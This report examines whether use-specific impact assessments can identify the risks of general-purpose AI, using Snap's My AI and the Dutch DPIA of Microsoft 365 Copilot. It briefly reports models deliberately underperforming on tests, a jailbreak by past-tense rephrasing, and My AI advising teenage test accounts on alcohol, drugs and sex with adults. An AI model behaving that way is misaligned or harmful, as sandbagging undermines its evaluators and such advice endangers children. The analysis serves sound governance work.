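# Can use-specific impact assessments identify the risks of general-purpose and frontier AI?

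## What an impact assessment asks and why a general-purpose model is hard to fit

An impact assessment is a structured document in which an organisation, before it starts to use a system, sets out what the system is for, whom it will affect, how it could harm them and what the organisation will do about that harm. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says in its explainer *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* that the aim is to make sure an organisation has weighed benefits against costs before it goes ahead. A use-specific impact assessment covers one defined use, in one setting, with identified groups of affected people.

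That form suits software that does one job, but a growing share of AI has done many since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and the same model can then draft a contract, debug a program or plan a holiday, often in products made by people the developer may never have met. Anyone who fills in "purpose" for such a model must either leave out most of its uses or write something too broad to be useful. People who study AI risk disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that risk exists only in a particular use, so assessors should wait until there is one to assess. Others hold that some dangers can be found only by examining the model itself, and that someone has to do this before it is put to any use.

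### Where the method comes from

Impact assessments began in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the findings in an environmental impact statement. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) credits these statements with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public, though not with ending environmental damage. Privacy and human rights specialists later developed their own versions. EU data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data, and to consult the national authority if the risk stays high.

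The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) gave a first outline of impact assessments for algorithms, written for a task force that New York City was about to set up on automated decisions. Reisman and colleagues published the full proposal in April 2018. Under it, a public agency would disclose a system's purpose and reach before buying it, assess it for bias and error, take public comments, give outside researchers access, and give people a way to challenge the result. The proposal went further than a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which organisations need not publish and which has no built-in outside review. Canada's government then made a checklist version compulsory for its own agencies. The EU AI Act added a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain deployers of high-risk systems. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*,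 Mantelero (2024) traces it back to data protection and human rights assessments. In May 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which gives guidance on AI impact assessments for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

### The six steps

An assessor starts by describing the use. ISO/IEC 42005 has separate headings for the system's purpose, its intended uses, its unintended uses and the environment in which it will run, including geographical area and language. The assessor then identifies the people affected. The standard distinguishes people whom the system affects directly from other interested parties. A person can be affected without using the system, as when a hiring tool rejects a job applicant. Next, the assessor lists the harms, including those from failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

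The fourth step is to rate each harm's likelihood and severity, which together decide which harms get attention first. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that points organisations to evidence for these ratings from the expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Most of that evidence is useless until someone has specified how the system will be used.

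After rating the risks, the assessor chooses safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Someone with authority then approves or rejects the system. The sixth step is a review, held on a fixed date or when something changes.

Even when all six steps go smoothly, an impact assessment describes harm only indirectly. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares five older kinds of assessment and concludes that an "impact" is always a proxy for harm, defined in terms an institution can act on. That proxy can differ greatly from what people actually suffer.

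### Models, systems and agents

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. An AI system is a product built on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. ISO/IEC 42005 is a standard for assessing AI systems. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its own work.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) attribute this generality to how the models are trained. Developers train a task-specific tool on examples paired with the right answers, so its task is set from the start. A language model instead learns to fill in missing words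 in enormous quantities of text, and what it learns is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained to do.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though usage varies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes specialised models, and the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models. It sets no threshold of computing power because the frontier moves. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as browsing the web or creating files, with little human involvement between steps.

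### One employer, two tools

A hypothetical employer with 2,000 staff and 6,000 job applications a year is considering two purchases. One is a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs. The other is a general assistant, a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, with a licence for every member of staff.

| Question | Tool that ranks applicants | General assistant for staff |
|---|---|---|
| What is the use? | Rank 6,000 applications a year; recruiters interview the top fifth | "Help staff with their work" |
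| Who is affected? | The applicants, and the recruiters | The staff, and anyone they type about: customers, colleagues, applicants, relatives |
| What could go wrong? | Unfair rejection by sex, age or disability; a leak of CVs | Wrong advice, leaks, insecure code, a slanted appraisal, and so on |
| How likely, how severe? | Test on last year's applications | Depends on what staff do with it |
| Which safeguards? | Correct the scoring; have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked CVs; offer an appeal | A usage policy; "check the output" |
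| When to review? | Each year, and whenever the vendor retrains the tool | Whenever the provider changes the model or staff find a new use |

An assessor can use the column for the ranking tool to estimate harm in numbers. Suppose 3,000 of the 6,000 applicants each year are women, and the top fifth of applicants get interviews. In a test on last year's applications, the tool puts 26% of the men and 14% of the women in that top fifth. If the two groups are equally qualified, 600 women should get interviews but only 420 do, a loss of 180 interviews a year. If the vendor corrects the scoring and the women's rate rises to 19%, the loss falls to 30, and a manager can decide whether that is acceptable. The estimate can still be wrong, because the record of who was a good applicant comes from earlier recruiters, who had their own prejudices. But the assessor knows what to measure, on whom, and what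 a better result would look like.

For the assistant, the problem starts in the first row. "Help staff with their work" is a vague answer because it rules nothing out, and this makes the safeguards vague too. For example, "Check the output" requires different checks for a translated menu than for a dismissal letter.

A general-purpose assistant can affect too many people in too many ways for an assessor to list them all. If each of the company's 2,000 employees makes ten requests on each of 220 working days, the assistant handles 4.4 million requests a year. Wang and colleagues give examples of how the concerns vary by request: suitable content for a children's story, invented facts and client confidentiality for a legal draft, and security holes for a piece of code. An assessor could go through the company job by job and still have harms left to record when the contract ended.

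The rating is impossible, at least before launch. Estimating likelihood requires some idea of how often staff will do the thing that might go wrong, and nobody has one yet. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the same point about general-purpose AI as a whole, that its risks are hard to measure without guessing how people will use it. Severity is no easier to rate. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a consensus among participants that harm depends on context. It gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

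Suppose a manager pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose AI assistant and asks for the best five. The employer is now using the assistant to rank applicants, but nobody has tested it on last year's data or checked a sample of the low-ranked CVs, and applicants cannot appeal. An assessor who anticipates this use can forbid it or assess it separately, but must also anticipate each further use.

### Four things the method takes for granted

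The ranking tool fits the form because four conditions hold, and the assistant breaks all of them to some degree.

An impact assessment has to start from a known purpose. The rest of the document derives from that purpose because the use decides which risks are relevant, according to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025). *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds an apparent paradox in that judgements of fairness require context, which a general-purpose model lacks.

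An impact assessment also needs a bounded setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Safety engineers have tried to analyse parts without a setting. One example in the paper is an electric motor that a carmaker might fit at every wheel, on the rear axle and at each front wheel, or only at the rear. The paper reports that covering all the variants was harder than analysing one actual design. An office assistant has more variants to cover than the motor, because staff can use it for whatever they think up.

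The people affected have to be identifiable. Otherwise the assessor cannot consult them or compare outcomes between groups, and people who are harmed may not know there was a decision they could appeal.

The last condition, that behaviour stays roughly the same after the assessment, is easy to overlook because ordinary software mostly meets it. The figure of 180 lost interviews stays accurate as long as the tool and the mix of applicants don't change. General-purpose models behave less predictably. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed. In other research, a model complied with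 a harmful request it had previously refused once someone rephrased it in the past tense. A deployer can also change what a system does without changing the model, by connecting it to a mailbox or a database.

Narrow tools fit the four conditions much better than general ones do, but the difference is one of degree. Watkins and colleagues described the harms of ordinary decision software as dispersed, aggregate and hard to anticipate, and pointed to harms that arise when a system is used in a social setting its designers had not pictured. ISO/IEC 42005 also lets assessors look beyond the official purpose to unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. The difference is large because unforeseen uses make up most of what the assistant does, but only a small part of what the ranking tool does.

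### Four kinds of risk

How much this matters depends on the kind of risk. The simplest kind is harm in a single use, such as the 180 interviews or a chatbot that gives one customer wrong advice. Use-specific assessments were designed for this kind of risk, and they also work for general-purpose models once someone has named the use.

Harm that adds up across many uses is harder for a use-specific assessment to identify. Suppose a fault in a popular model makes ranking tools reject one sound application in every thousand. At the invented employer that comes to six applications a year, which an assessor might reasonably call tolerable. If ten thousand employers of the same size use tools built on the same model, the tools wrongly reject 60,000 applications a year. Because the fault is the same everywhere, many of these may come from the same people, who then get no interviews at all. All ten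 thousand assessors could fill in the form correctly without the total appearing in any of their documents. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, so that a fault in one model can spread to every product that depends on it.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or injury or very large damage, and each law sets its own threshold. The rating step fails here for a different reason. There are few or no past cases from which to estimate likelihood, and any one deployer's share of the danger appears to be zero. An employer that buys an office assistant has no reason to list chemical weapons as a possible harm. Yet Kolt (2024) points out that tools made for drug discovery can be used to design such weapons, and a person who tries to do this will not complete an impact assessment.

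An emergent hazard is a danger that arises from an ability or behaviour nobody designed or specified in advance. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as those that appear unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training setup. A deployer's assessor learns what a system can do mostly from the provider, which cannot report capabilities it has not yet discovered.

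These kinds overlap. "Emergent" describes where a danger comes from and "catastrophic" how large it is, and an emergent ability can be quite harmless.

### Risk in the use, risk in the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) place a version of the dispute, whether rules should cover models or their uses, at the heart of frontier AI policy. They would regulate the large developers instead. Before anyone can settle what to regulate, they need to answer the narrower question of where a risk can be found.

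The best-known argument for assessing the use rather than the model comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They give the example of a phishing email, a fraudulent message that lures someone into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A developer who wants a model that never writes phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails. So whether an output is dangerous depends on facts outside the model, and a tester who has only the model cannot know them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reaches a similar position from safety engineering, which treats safety as a property of a whole system and never of one component. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which is about managing the risks of the models themselves,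 concedes that harmfulness may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see.

The case for assessing the model itself rests on an argument about inability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out this argument as one way to justify releasing a model. If a model cannot do something, no use of it can lead to a harm that requires that ability. A tester who establishes the inability has therefore ruled out such harms for every use, including uses nobody has thought of, which the assessor of the office assistant could not do. The method is a capability evaluation, a test of a model's abilities that is not tied to one particular use.

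A model's inability to do a task can rule out a danger, but passing a hard virology test shows only that a danger is possible. The size of the danger still depends on who has access, what else they need and what stands in their way. Evidence of inability can also be weak, because it consists of failures on tasks that stand in for the real ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments and now more often distinguish tests from real use.

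A model's tendencies matter as well as its abilities. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) draws attention to tendencies that affect behaviour across many tasks but do not show up in scores on any of them, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Someone assessing a model for use in hiring would have little reason to test for sycophancy.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also want testers to probe models for new attack abilities so that defenders get early warning. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), claims only that developers should sometimes intervene at the level of the model and sometimes elsewhere. But that claim is about where to fix a problem, which can differ from where the problem is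 found. For example, testers might discover that a model writes phishing emails well, while email filters stop the emails themselves.

The remaining dispute is factual, and cases can provide evidence. A harm supports the use position if the model had passed its tests and only the setting revealed the danger, and the model position if testers found a hazard that no assessor of a defined use would have had reason to record. The second kind of case is easy to misjudge in hindsight, because after an incident almost anything can be described as a use, with a purpose, a setting and a list of victims, and the risk missing from the assessment looks obvious. The fair comparison is with what an assessor could have written the day before the incident.

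## Snap's My AI: a data protection assessment of an open-ended chatbot

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, added a chatbot called My AI to the app in February 2023. Users can bring up any subject, and the answers come from OpenAI's GPT technology. My AI is as open-ended as the invented office assistant, but many of its users are teenagers. UK law required a DPIA for it, so Snap wrote one and then rewrote it four times. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, obtained every version and published a long decision about them, so readers can see what Snap had written down and when.

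### Five versions in nine months

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid tier, on 27 February and to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives the dates of Snap's five DPIAs.

| Version | Date | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Three days before the launch to subscribers |
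| Second | 13 April 2023 | Six days before the launch to all UK users |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demanded all versions on the same day |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Snap sent it to the ICO that day |
| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | Almost seven weeks after the ICO's preliminary notice |

The ICO first met Snap about the chatbot on 20 April, the day after the general launch. When the ICO asked informally for the DPIA, Snap declined, saying it was a "live document" that it was still updating. Snap answered the formal demand with partly redacted copies, and the ICO had to ask again before it received unredacted ones on 5 June.

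On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) puts the number of My AI users in the UK at several million. The proposed order would have stopped Snap from processing their data for the chatbot until the ICO confirmed that Snap had a compliant DPIA, which in practice would have taken My AI offline in the UK.

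By law, a DPIA must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out safeguards. The ICO provisionally found fault with the first four versions of Snap's DPIA on each of these points. Snap had not explained how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept each kind of data. It had not clearly described the sensitive data that users would type in, although users in its own log of problem answers had mentioned their ethnic origin and sexual orientation. It had not considered how talking to a chatbot differs from typing into a search box. The risk assessment was a table of one-word ratings with no reasons.

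The entry in that table for users aged 13 to 17 nearly decided the case. Snap rated harm to them as "probable" and "significant" and the overall risk as "high". The rating was still "high" after safeguards, and Snap had marked the risk as "accepted". That rating obliged Snap to consult the ICO before the launch, which it had not done. Snap replied that the rating was a mistake. It said that meetings in February had settled on "medium", but someone had written down the wrong word and nobody had noticed it in the next three versions. The ICO accepted a senior executive's signed witness statement to that effect, but remarked that Snap had called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous". If the explanation is right, probably nobody who approved either launch had read the DPIA closely.

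### "Purpose" when the user picks the topic

In the fifth DPIA Snap gave four purposes: to personalise the chatbot, to improve it, to show advertisements that fit the conversation, and to keep the feature safe and secure. None of these limits what a user might talk about. They are about as vague as "help staff with their work", yet the ICO was satisfied. The reason is that data protection law is concerned with why the company handles the data, and Snap's reasons are the same whether a user asks about tacos or about self-harm. (The example in the first four versions was indeed a user looking for the best Mexican food in town.)

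Snap described the "nature of the processing" in a similar way, by tracing what happens to the data. When a user sends a message, Snap passes it to OpenAI together with some earlier messages, a label showing whether the user is under 18, the user's city or region if they share their location, and Snap's instructions on how to answer. OpenAI's model returns a reply. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms, and if it finds one, the user sees an error message instead. Certain queries bring up vetted information and self-help resources. If a message suggests the user wants to buy something, Snap shares it with Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement. Snap keeps conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account, and keeps the technical data about each query for up to 180 days.

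The ICO praised this step-by-step account, and it is the part of the DPIA that works best for a general-purpose model. Users can discuss anything, but their data always takes one of a few known routes, so an assessor can find a leak, an overlong retention period or an undisclosed recipient without predicting what people will discuss. The account does not help identify harm from the content of a conversation, because a chat about homework and a chat about meeting a stranger follow the same route through the same companies.

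Even the routes changed while Snap was describing them. Snap added voice notes between the fourth and fifth DPIAs. It also changed the notice that users see when they first open the chatbot. The first three DPIAs relied on a line in that notice telling users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap moved the line to a support page without giving a reason, and did not put a revised notice in place until December 2023.

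### Teenagers and an "AI best friend"

About 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK are aged 13 to 17. Snap sometimes tests new features on subscribers first, and while My AI was available only to them, teenagers in that age group made up about 35.5% of its daily users. In the two DPIAs that preceded the launches, Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for teenagers but listed no additional measures for them.

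The fifth version of the assessment describes several safeguards for younger users. Snap uses the lower of a user's declared and inferred ages, and instructs the model to answer younger users appropriately on subjects such as alcohol. In the opening notice, Snap tells teenagers to speak to an adult if they are unsure about an answer. Parents can see whether their child is using the chatbot, and Snap later let them turn it off. Other controls are meant to stop My AI from writing school essays. Snap worked through all 15 principles of the ICO's children's code and concluded that these measures lowered the risk of unsuitable content from "high" to "medium".

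The fifth DPIA is less convincing on sensitive disclosures. Snap acknowledged that people might tell an "AI best friend" about their health, sexuality or religion. Elsewhere it concluded that people were "likely if anything to be more tentative" about disclosing information to My AI than to older search-type services. Both could be true, since most people could be cautious while a minority confide everything. But the claim about caution was a prediction, and the ICO expressly declined to judge it.

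Some later evidence counts against the prediction. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* cites a Dutch survey of around 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, in which 51% of those who used AI sometimes gave a chatbot personal information. About 23% said they sometimes shared more with it than with the person closest to them. SOMI is campaigning against Snap, and the survey covers chatbots in general, leaves out the youngest teenagers and does not compare chatbots with search engines, as Snap's claim did. Still, the 23% figure suggests that some young people are not very tentative about what they tell a chatbot.

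### Why the ICO closed the case

The ICO announced on 21 May 2024 that it was satisfied with the fifth DPIA. It did not issue an enforcement notice, because the notice would have ordered Snap to produce a compliant assessment and Snap had already done so. The ICO assessed Snap's compliance as of 22 November 2023. It made no final finding on whether the earlier DPIAs broke the law, even though My AI had by then been running for almost nine months. In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), executive director Stephen Almond called the investigation a "warning shot for industry".

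Other companies can use the decision as a guide to what the ICO expects of a DPIA for generative AI. They should trace the data through every outside supplier, including the one that runs the model, and consider how a chatbot changes what people disclose, compared with the service it resembles. They should also give reasons for each rating. The ICO gave Snap credit for explaining which other safeguards it had considered and why it had rejected them. Children who use the product need measures of their own.

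These findings concern the quality of the reasoning in the assessment. The ICO cited a High Court judgment under which a company must exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry". A company fails that standard if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking, so a regulator can approve an assessment without agreeing with it. The ICO did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for its processing, and it did not report any test of the chatbot itself.

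The fifth DPIA covers both harmful advice and emotional dependence, because the ICO reads "rights and freedoms" as including human rights in general. Snap's list of seven risks begins with biased, harmful or misleading answers. It also includes the risk that teenagers will rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. The other five risks are mostly about data, such as leaks, location and information about third parties. A DPIA could therefore cover these dangers, but the ICO's legal question did not extend to how often they occurred or whether the safeguards worked.

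### What testers, states and a court found

*The Washington Post* had tested the chatbot long before Snap wrote that list. It published conversations from its test accounts on 14 March 2023, about two weeks after the first launch. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) recounts in a lawsuit against Snap that My AI advised a user posing as a 15-year-old on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent, and gave a user posing as a 13-year-old suggestions for having sex with an adult. Snap finished its second DPIA a month after the article, still with no measures specific to children, and opened My AI to everyone the following week.

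The fair test of foresight is the first DPIA, dated three days before launch, because harmful answers had been in the news for eight months by the time of the fifth version, which lists them. The first version identified the right group, teenagers, and its risk rating for them was right if taken at face value, but it contained nothing that would have protected them.

Some people at Snap apparently saw the problem. States Newsroom's *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, senior engineering managers called the rollout "reckless" because the chatbot had not been tested enough, and employees warned that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Utah, which is suing Snap, chose these extracts. Snap replied that it had added safety and privacy protections since the launch and continued to monitor the chatbot.

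Utah's own tests bear on whether those protections work. The state filed its complaint on 30 June 2025, nineteen months after the fifth DPIA, and alleges that My AI "continues to guide minors" in ways that violate Snap's rules. My AI told a 15-year-old test account how to flirt with an adult teacher, and suggested a sexual remark when the tester asked to go further. It kept chatting with a user who claimed to be eight. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection also found that restarting the app bypassed the opening notice. The tests show that telling the model a user's age group, a safeguard Snap had relied on heavily, can fail. They do not prove that "medium" was the wrong rating, because a few bad answers selected by investigators do not give a failure rate.

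The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced on 16 January 2025 that it had referred a complaint about My AI and young users to the Department of Justice (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). The complaint was not public. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint misread the statute and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. West Virginia sued on 5 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), and alleges that Snap rushed the chatbot to minors after only brief testing. The claims in both state lawsuits are allegations.

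On 17 September 2026 the regional court in Cologne, Germany, ruled on a question that the ICO had left open. Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026) barred Snap's UK subsidiary from using personal data from My AI for advertising without a legal basis, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Föhlisch explains in *LG Köln* that sensitive data requires explicit consent even when users volunteer it unprompted. Hesse notes in *Landgericht Köln* (2026) that the judgment is not yet final. The ICO had commended Snap's fifth DPIA for describing in detail the flow of data to its advertising partner, but a detailed description does not make a practice lawful.

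There is less evidence on emotional dependence. Utah argues that Snap encourages children to form unhealthy attachments to My AI by marketing it as a "friend" and placing it above users' real friends in the chat list. It cites research suggesting that children readily trust AI systems that seem friendly. Snap identified the risk in 2023, but none of this evidence measures loneliness or isolation among My AI's users, so the size of the risk is still unknown.

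The harmful advice fits the argument that risk lies in the use. Tips on candles and music are harmless to an adult but dangerous to a 13-year-old, and someone testing only OpenAI's model would not have known whether an adult or a child was asking. Snap did know, because it had its users' ages. An assessor in February 2023 could not have listed every subject teenagers would raise, but opening an account as a 13-year-old and asking about alcohol, drugs and sex would have been enough to find this risk.

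## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a Dutch assessment of a general office assistant

Dutch public bodies considering buying Microsoft 365 Copilot hired an outside firm to examine it and published the findings, whereas Snap wrote the DPIA of its own chatbot. Copilot is about as close as any real product to the invented employer's general assistant. It drafts, summarises and answers questions inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and the paid version can use an organisation's documents and email to do so.

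The consultancy Privacy Company carried out the assessment for two buyers. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, and SLM Rijk is an office in the Ministry of Justice and Security that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for the Dutch government. Each published its own version in December 2024. SURF's version ran to 213 pages and listed four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to Computable, a Dutch IT news site. The government version listed four high risks and six low ones, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart*.

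Both buyers told their members to wait. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reported that SURF advised against using Copilot for the time being. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from the ministry's negotiators to government IT chiefs, said that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with data protection law and that Microsoft had so far made no concrete promises to change this.

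### Narrowing the product until it could be tested

Nobody can test everything an office assistant might do, so Privacy Company limited its assessment for SURF to one kind of customer, a Dutch educational institution, and one licence, the paid education add-on that lets Copilot read files in SharePoint and OneDrive and mail in Exchange. Microsoft doesn't offer that licence to anyone under 18, so the users were staff and adult students. Privacy Company also based its ratings on certain settings, such as having Copilot's access to the Bing search engine switched off.

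Within those limits, the assessors did two kinds of testing. They used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser while intercepting the network traffic to see what the software sent to Microsoft. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025), which draws on the 217-page update of the assessment, reports that they recorded 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic messages that software sends about how someone is using it. The assessors also examined how Microsoft responds when users exercise their legal right to see their own data. In the first round, the responses were incomplete and hard to understand.

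The other kind of testing used sample tasks. In one, a tester asked Copilot about international data transfers, with ten articles available to it in SharePoint. Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but cited the same one of the ten articles as the source for all of them. A tester with only ten articles to check can spot that mistake in minutes, but an ordinary user with thousands of files might not.

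The assessors rated each risk, using red for high and amber for medium. The ratings partly reflect how much Microsoft had disclosed. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) explains that two risks stayed at medium partly because Microsoft had not supplied enough information to justify a lower rating. This is a sensible way to treat a supplier that won't answer questions, but it means a rating can fall because Microsoft publishes a document, even if the software stays the same.

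### Four high risks and what Microsoft did about them

Three of the four high risks concerned data about people's use of Copilot, and the fourth concerned what Copilot writes. The table lists the December 2024 findings, Microsoft's response, and the ratings in SURF's September 2025 update.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users could not get a full, readable copy of the data about them | Gave better access to diagnostic data and explained the empty fields | Low |
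| Copilot could generate false or incomplete personal data | Added a filter for judgements about employees; promised changes to the interface | Medium |
| Microsoft had not documented what usage data it collected | Published fuller documentation | Low |
| Microsoft could keep usage data so long that someone might re-identify the users | Capped retention at 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |

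The method worked best on data retention. Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a summary by the security service for Dutch municipalities, explains that Microsoft had allowed itself to keep usage data for as long as a user remained a customer, plus 180 days. For a long-serving official, that could exceed ten years. In a letter to SLM Rijk, Microsoft committed to introducing the 18-month limit by 4 April 2025. The assessors had found a specific defect that Microsoft could correct, and Microsoft largely did so, although Privacy Company still considers 18 months excessive.

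A single college would probably not have achieved this. SURF and SLM Rijk were negotiating for a large part of the Dutch public sector, and a Microsoft chief technology officer answered them. In *Microsoft Update*, the company's account of its response, de Ranitz says the measures would benefit all its commercial customers. When many employers use the same faulty product, each may see only a tolerable share of the harm. Here, using the same product also helped customers, because one group of buyers paid for the assessment and Microsoft applied the corrections everywhere.

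Inaccurate personal data was a harder problem. In the first assessment, the assessors worried that Copilot would state something false about a person, a colleague would believe it, and the person would suffer at work or financially. Microsoft puts a warning under every answer, but the assessors thought users were still too likely to miss errors, partly because chat windows make people more trusting. They wanted Microsoft to add "friction", meaning features that make people stop and check. By September 2025 Microsoft had promised such features but had not released them, and it kept the details confidential.

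Microsoft had released a "Workplace Harms" filter. Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, a post on Microsoft's Dutch site, says the filter helps stop Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their workplace communications. The filter is meant to block one harmful use for every customer at once. But Microsoft had published only four sentences about its purpose, as PPC Land reports, and customers could not adjust it. An employer therefore cannot tell which requests the filter will catch. A university also cannot tell whether Microsoft's separate filter for harmful content will block legitimate work on subjects that are more controversial in other countries than in the Netherlands.

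The September update listed two medium and nine low risks, and SURF no longer advised against using Copilot. Instead, it recommended caution and told institutions to weigh the risks of each type of use. It planned another review in about six months and warned that the medium risks could return to high. According to Kimmijser, the reassessment that Microsoft reported on 27 May 2026 left both the advice and the two medium risks in place. Kimmijser's post emphasises that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly, which accurately reflects SURF's position but is much more favourable than SURF's wording in September.

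### What a sample of tasks can establish

Testing sample tasks can prove that a fault exists, but it is a poor way to measure how common the fault is. One muddled list of papers is enough to establish that Copilot can misattribute sources. But suppose that testers enter 300 prompts and find no errors. By a standard rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials), they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At the invented employer, with its 4.4 million requests a year, a rate just under 1% would still produce almost 44,000 wrong answers a year. That limit also holds only if the 300 prompts are a random sample of what staff will ask, and testers can't draw such a sample before launch because staff haven't made any requests yet.

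As a partial remedy, SURF asked institutions for copies of every complaint about inaccurate personal data or faulty filtering. Complaints come from real use, so they are better evidence than invented prompts. But they will undercount the errors, because people complain only about what they notice, and the person a false answer describes may never see it.

Like Snap's account of its data flows, the traffic analysis would not show that a manager had pasted in forty CVs. A DPIA is also about personal data, so insecure code or bad legal advice falls outside it unless someone's data is involved.

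Assessing one licence also leaves out other versions of the product. *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*, in Eindhoven University of Technology's news outlet Cursor, relayed an assurance that staff could continue to use the "regular" Copilot, since SURF's advice applied only to the version that reads internal documents. Privacy Company had not assessed the regular version, so its assessment is no evidence for that assurance, though it may well be right. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst warned that consumer versions of Copilot could appear inside Microsoft's office programs even after an organisation had blocked them, unless an administrator also turned off that access.

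Some of the recommended settings create new problems. For example, the privacy advice is to switch Bing off, because otherwise Microsoft can use data from Copilot for its own commercial purposes. But Informatiebeveiligingsdienst points out that without Bing, Copilot relies on older information and its answers become less accurate. An institution that follows the advice may therefore worsen one of the two risks still rated medium, and only someone who knows what its staff will ask Copilot can judge whether the added privacy justifies the loss of accuracy.

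### Why each organisation still needs its own assessment

Under data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the processing. When SURF and a partner organisation sought advice on Google's office software in 2021, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treated the schools and universities as responsible. Responsibility is divided the same way for Copilot. De Ranitz describes the central DPIA as support for organisations that must carry out their own, and Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a template to adapt.

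Another practical reason is that SURF's nine low risks are low only if the institution takes the recommended measures, and many of those depend on local conditions. Copilot follows an organisation's existing access permissions, so if a personnel file has been left open to all staff, its contents can appear in an answer to any employee who asks a relevant question. The organisation can restrict access and label sensitive files, but the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst says this takes a lot of time and most municipalities have not done it. Privacy Company could warn about badly managed permissions in general, but it could not inspect every municipality's folders.

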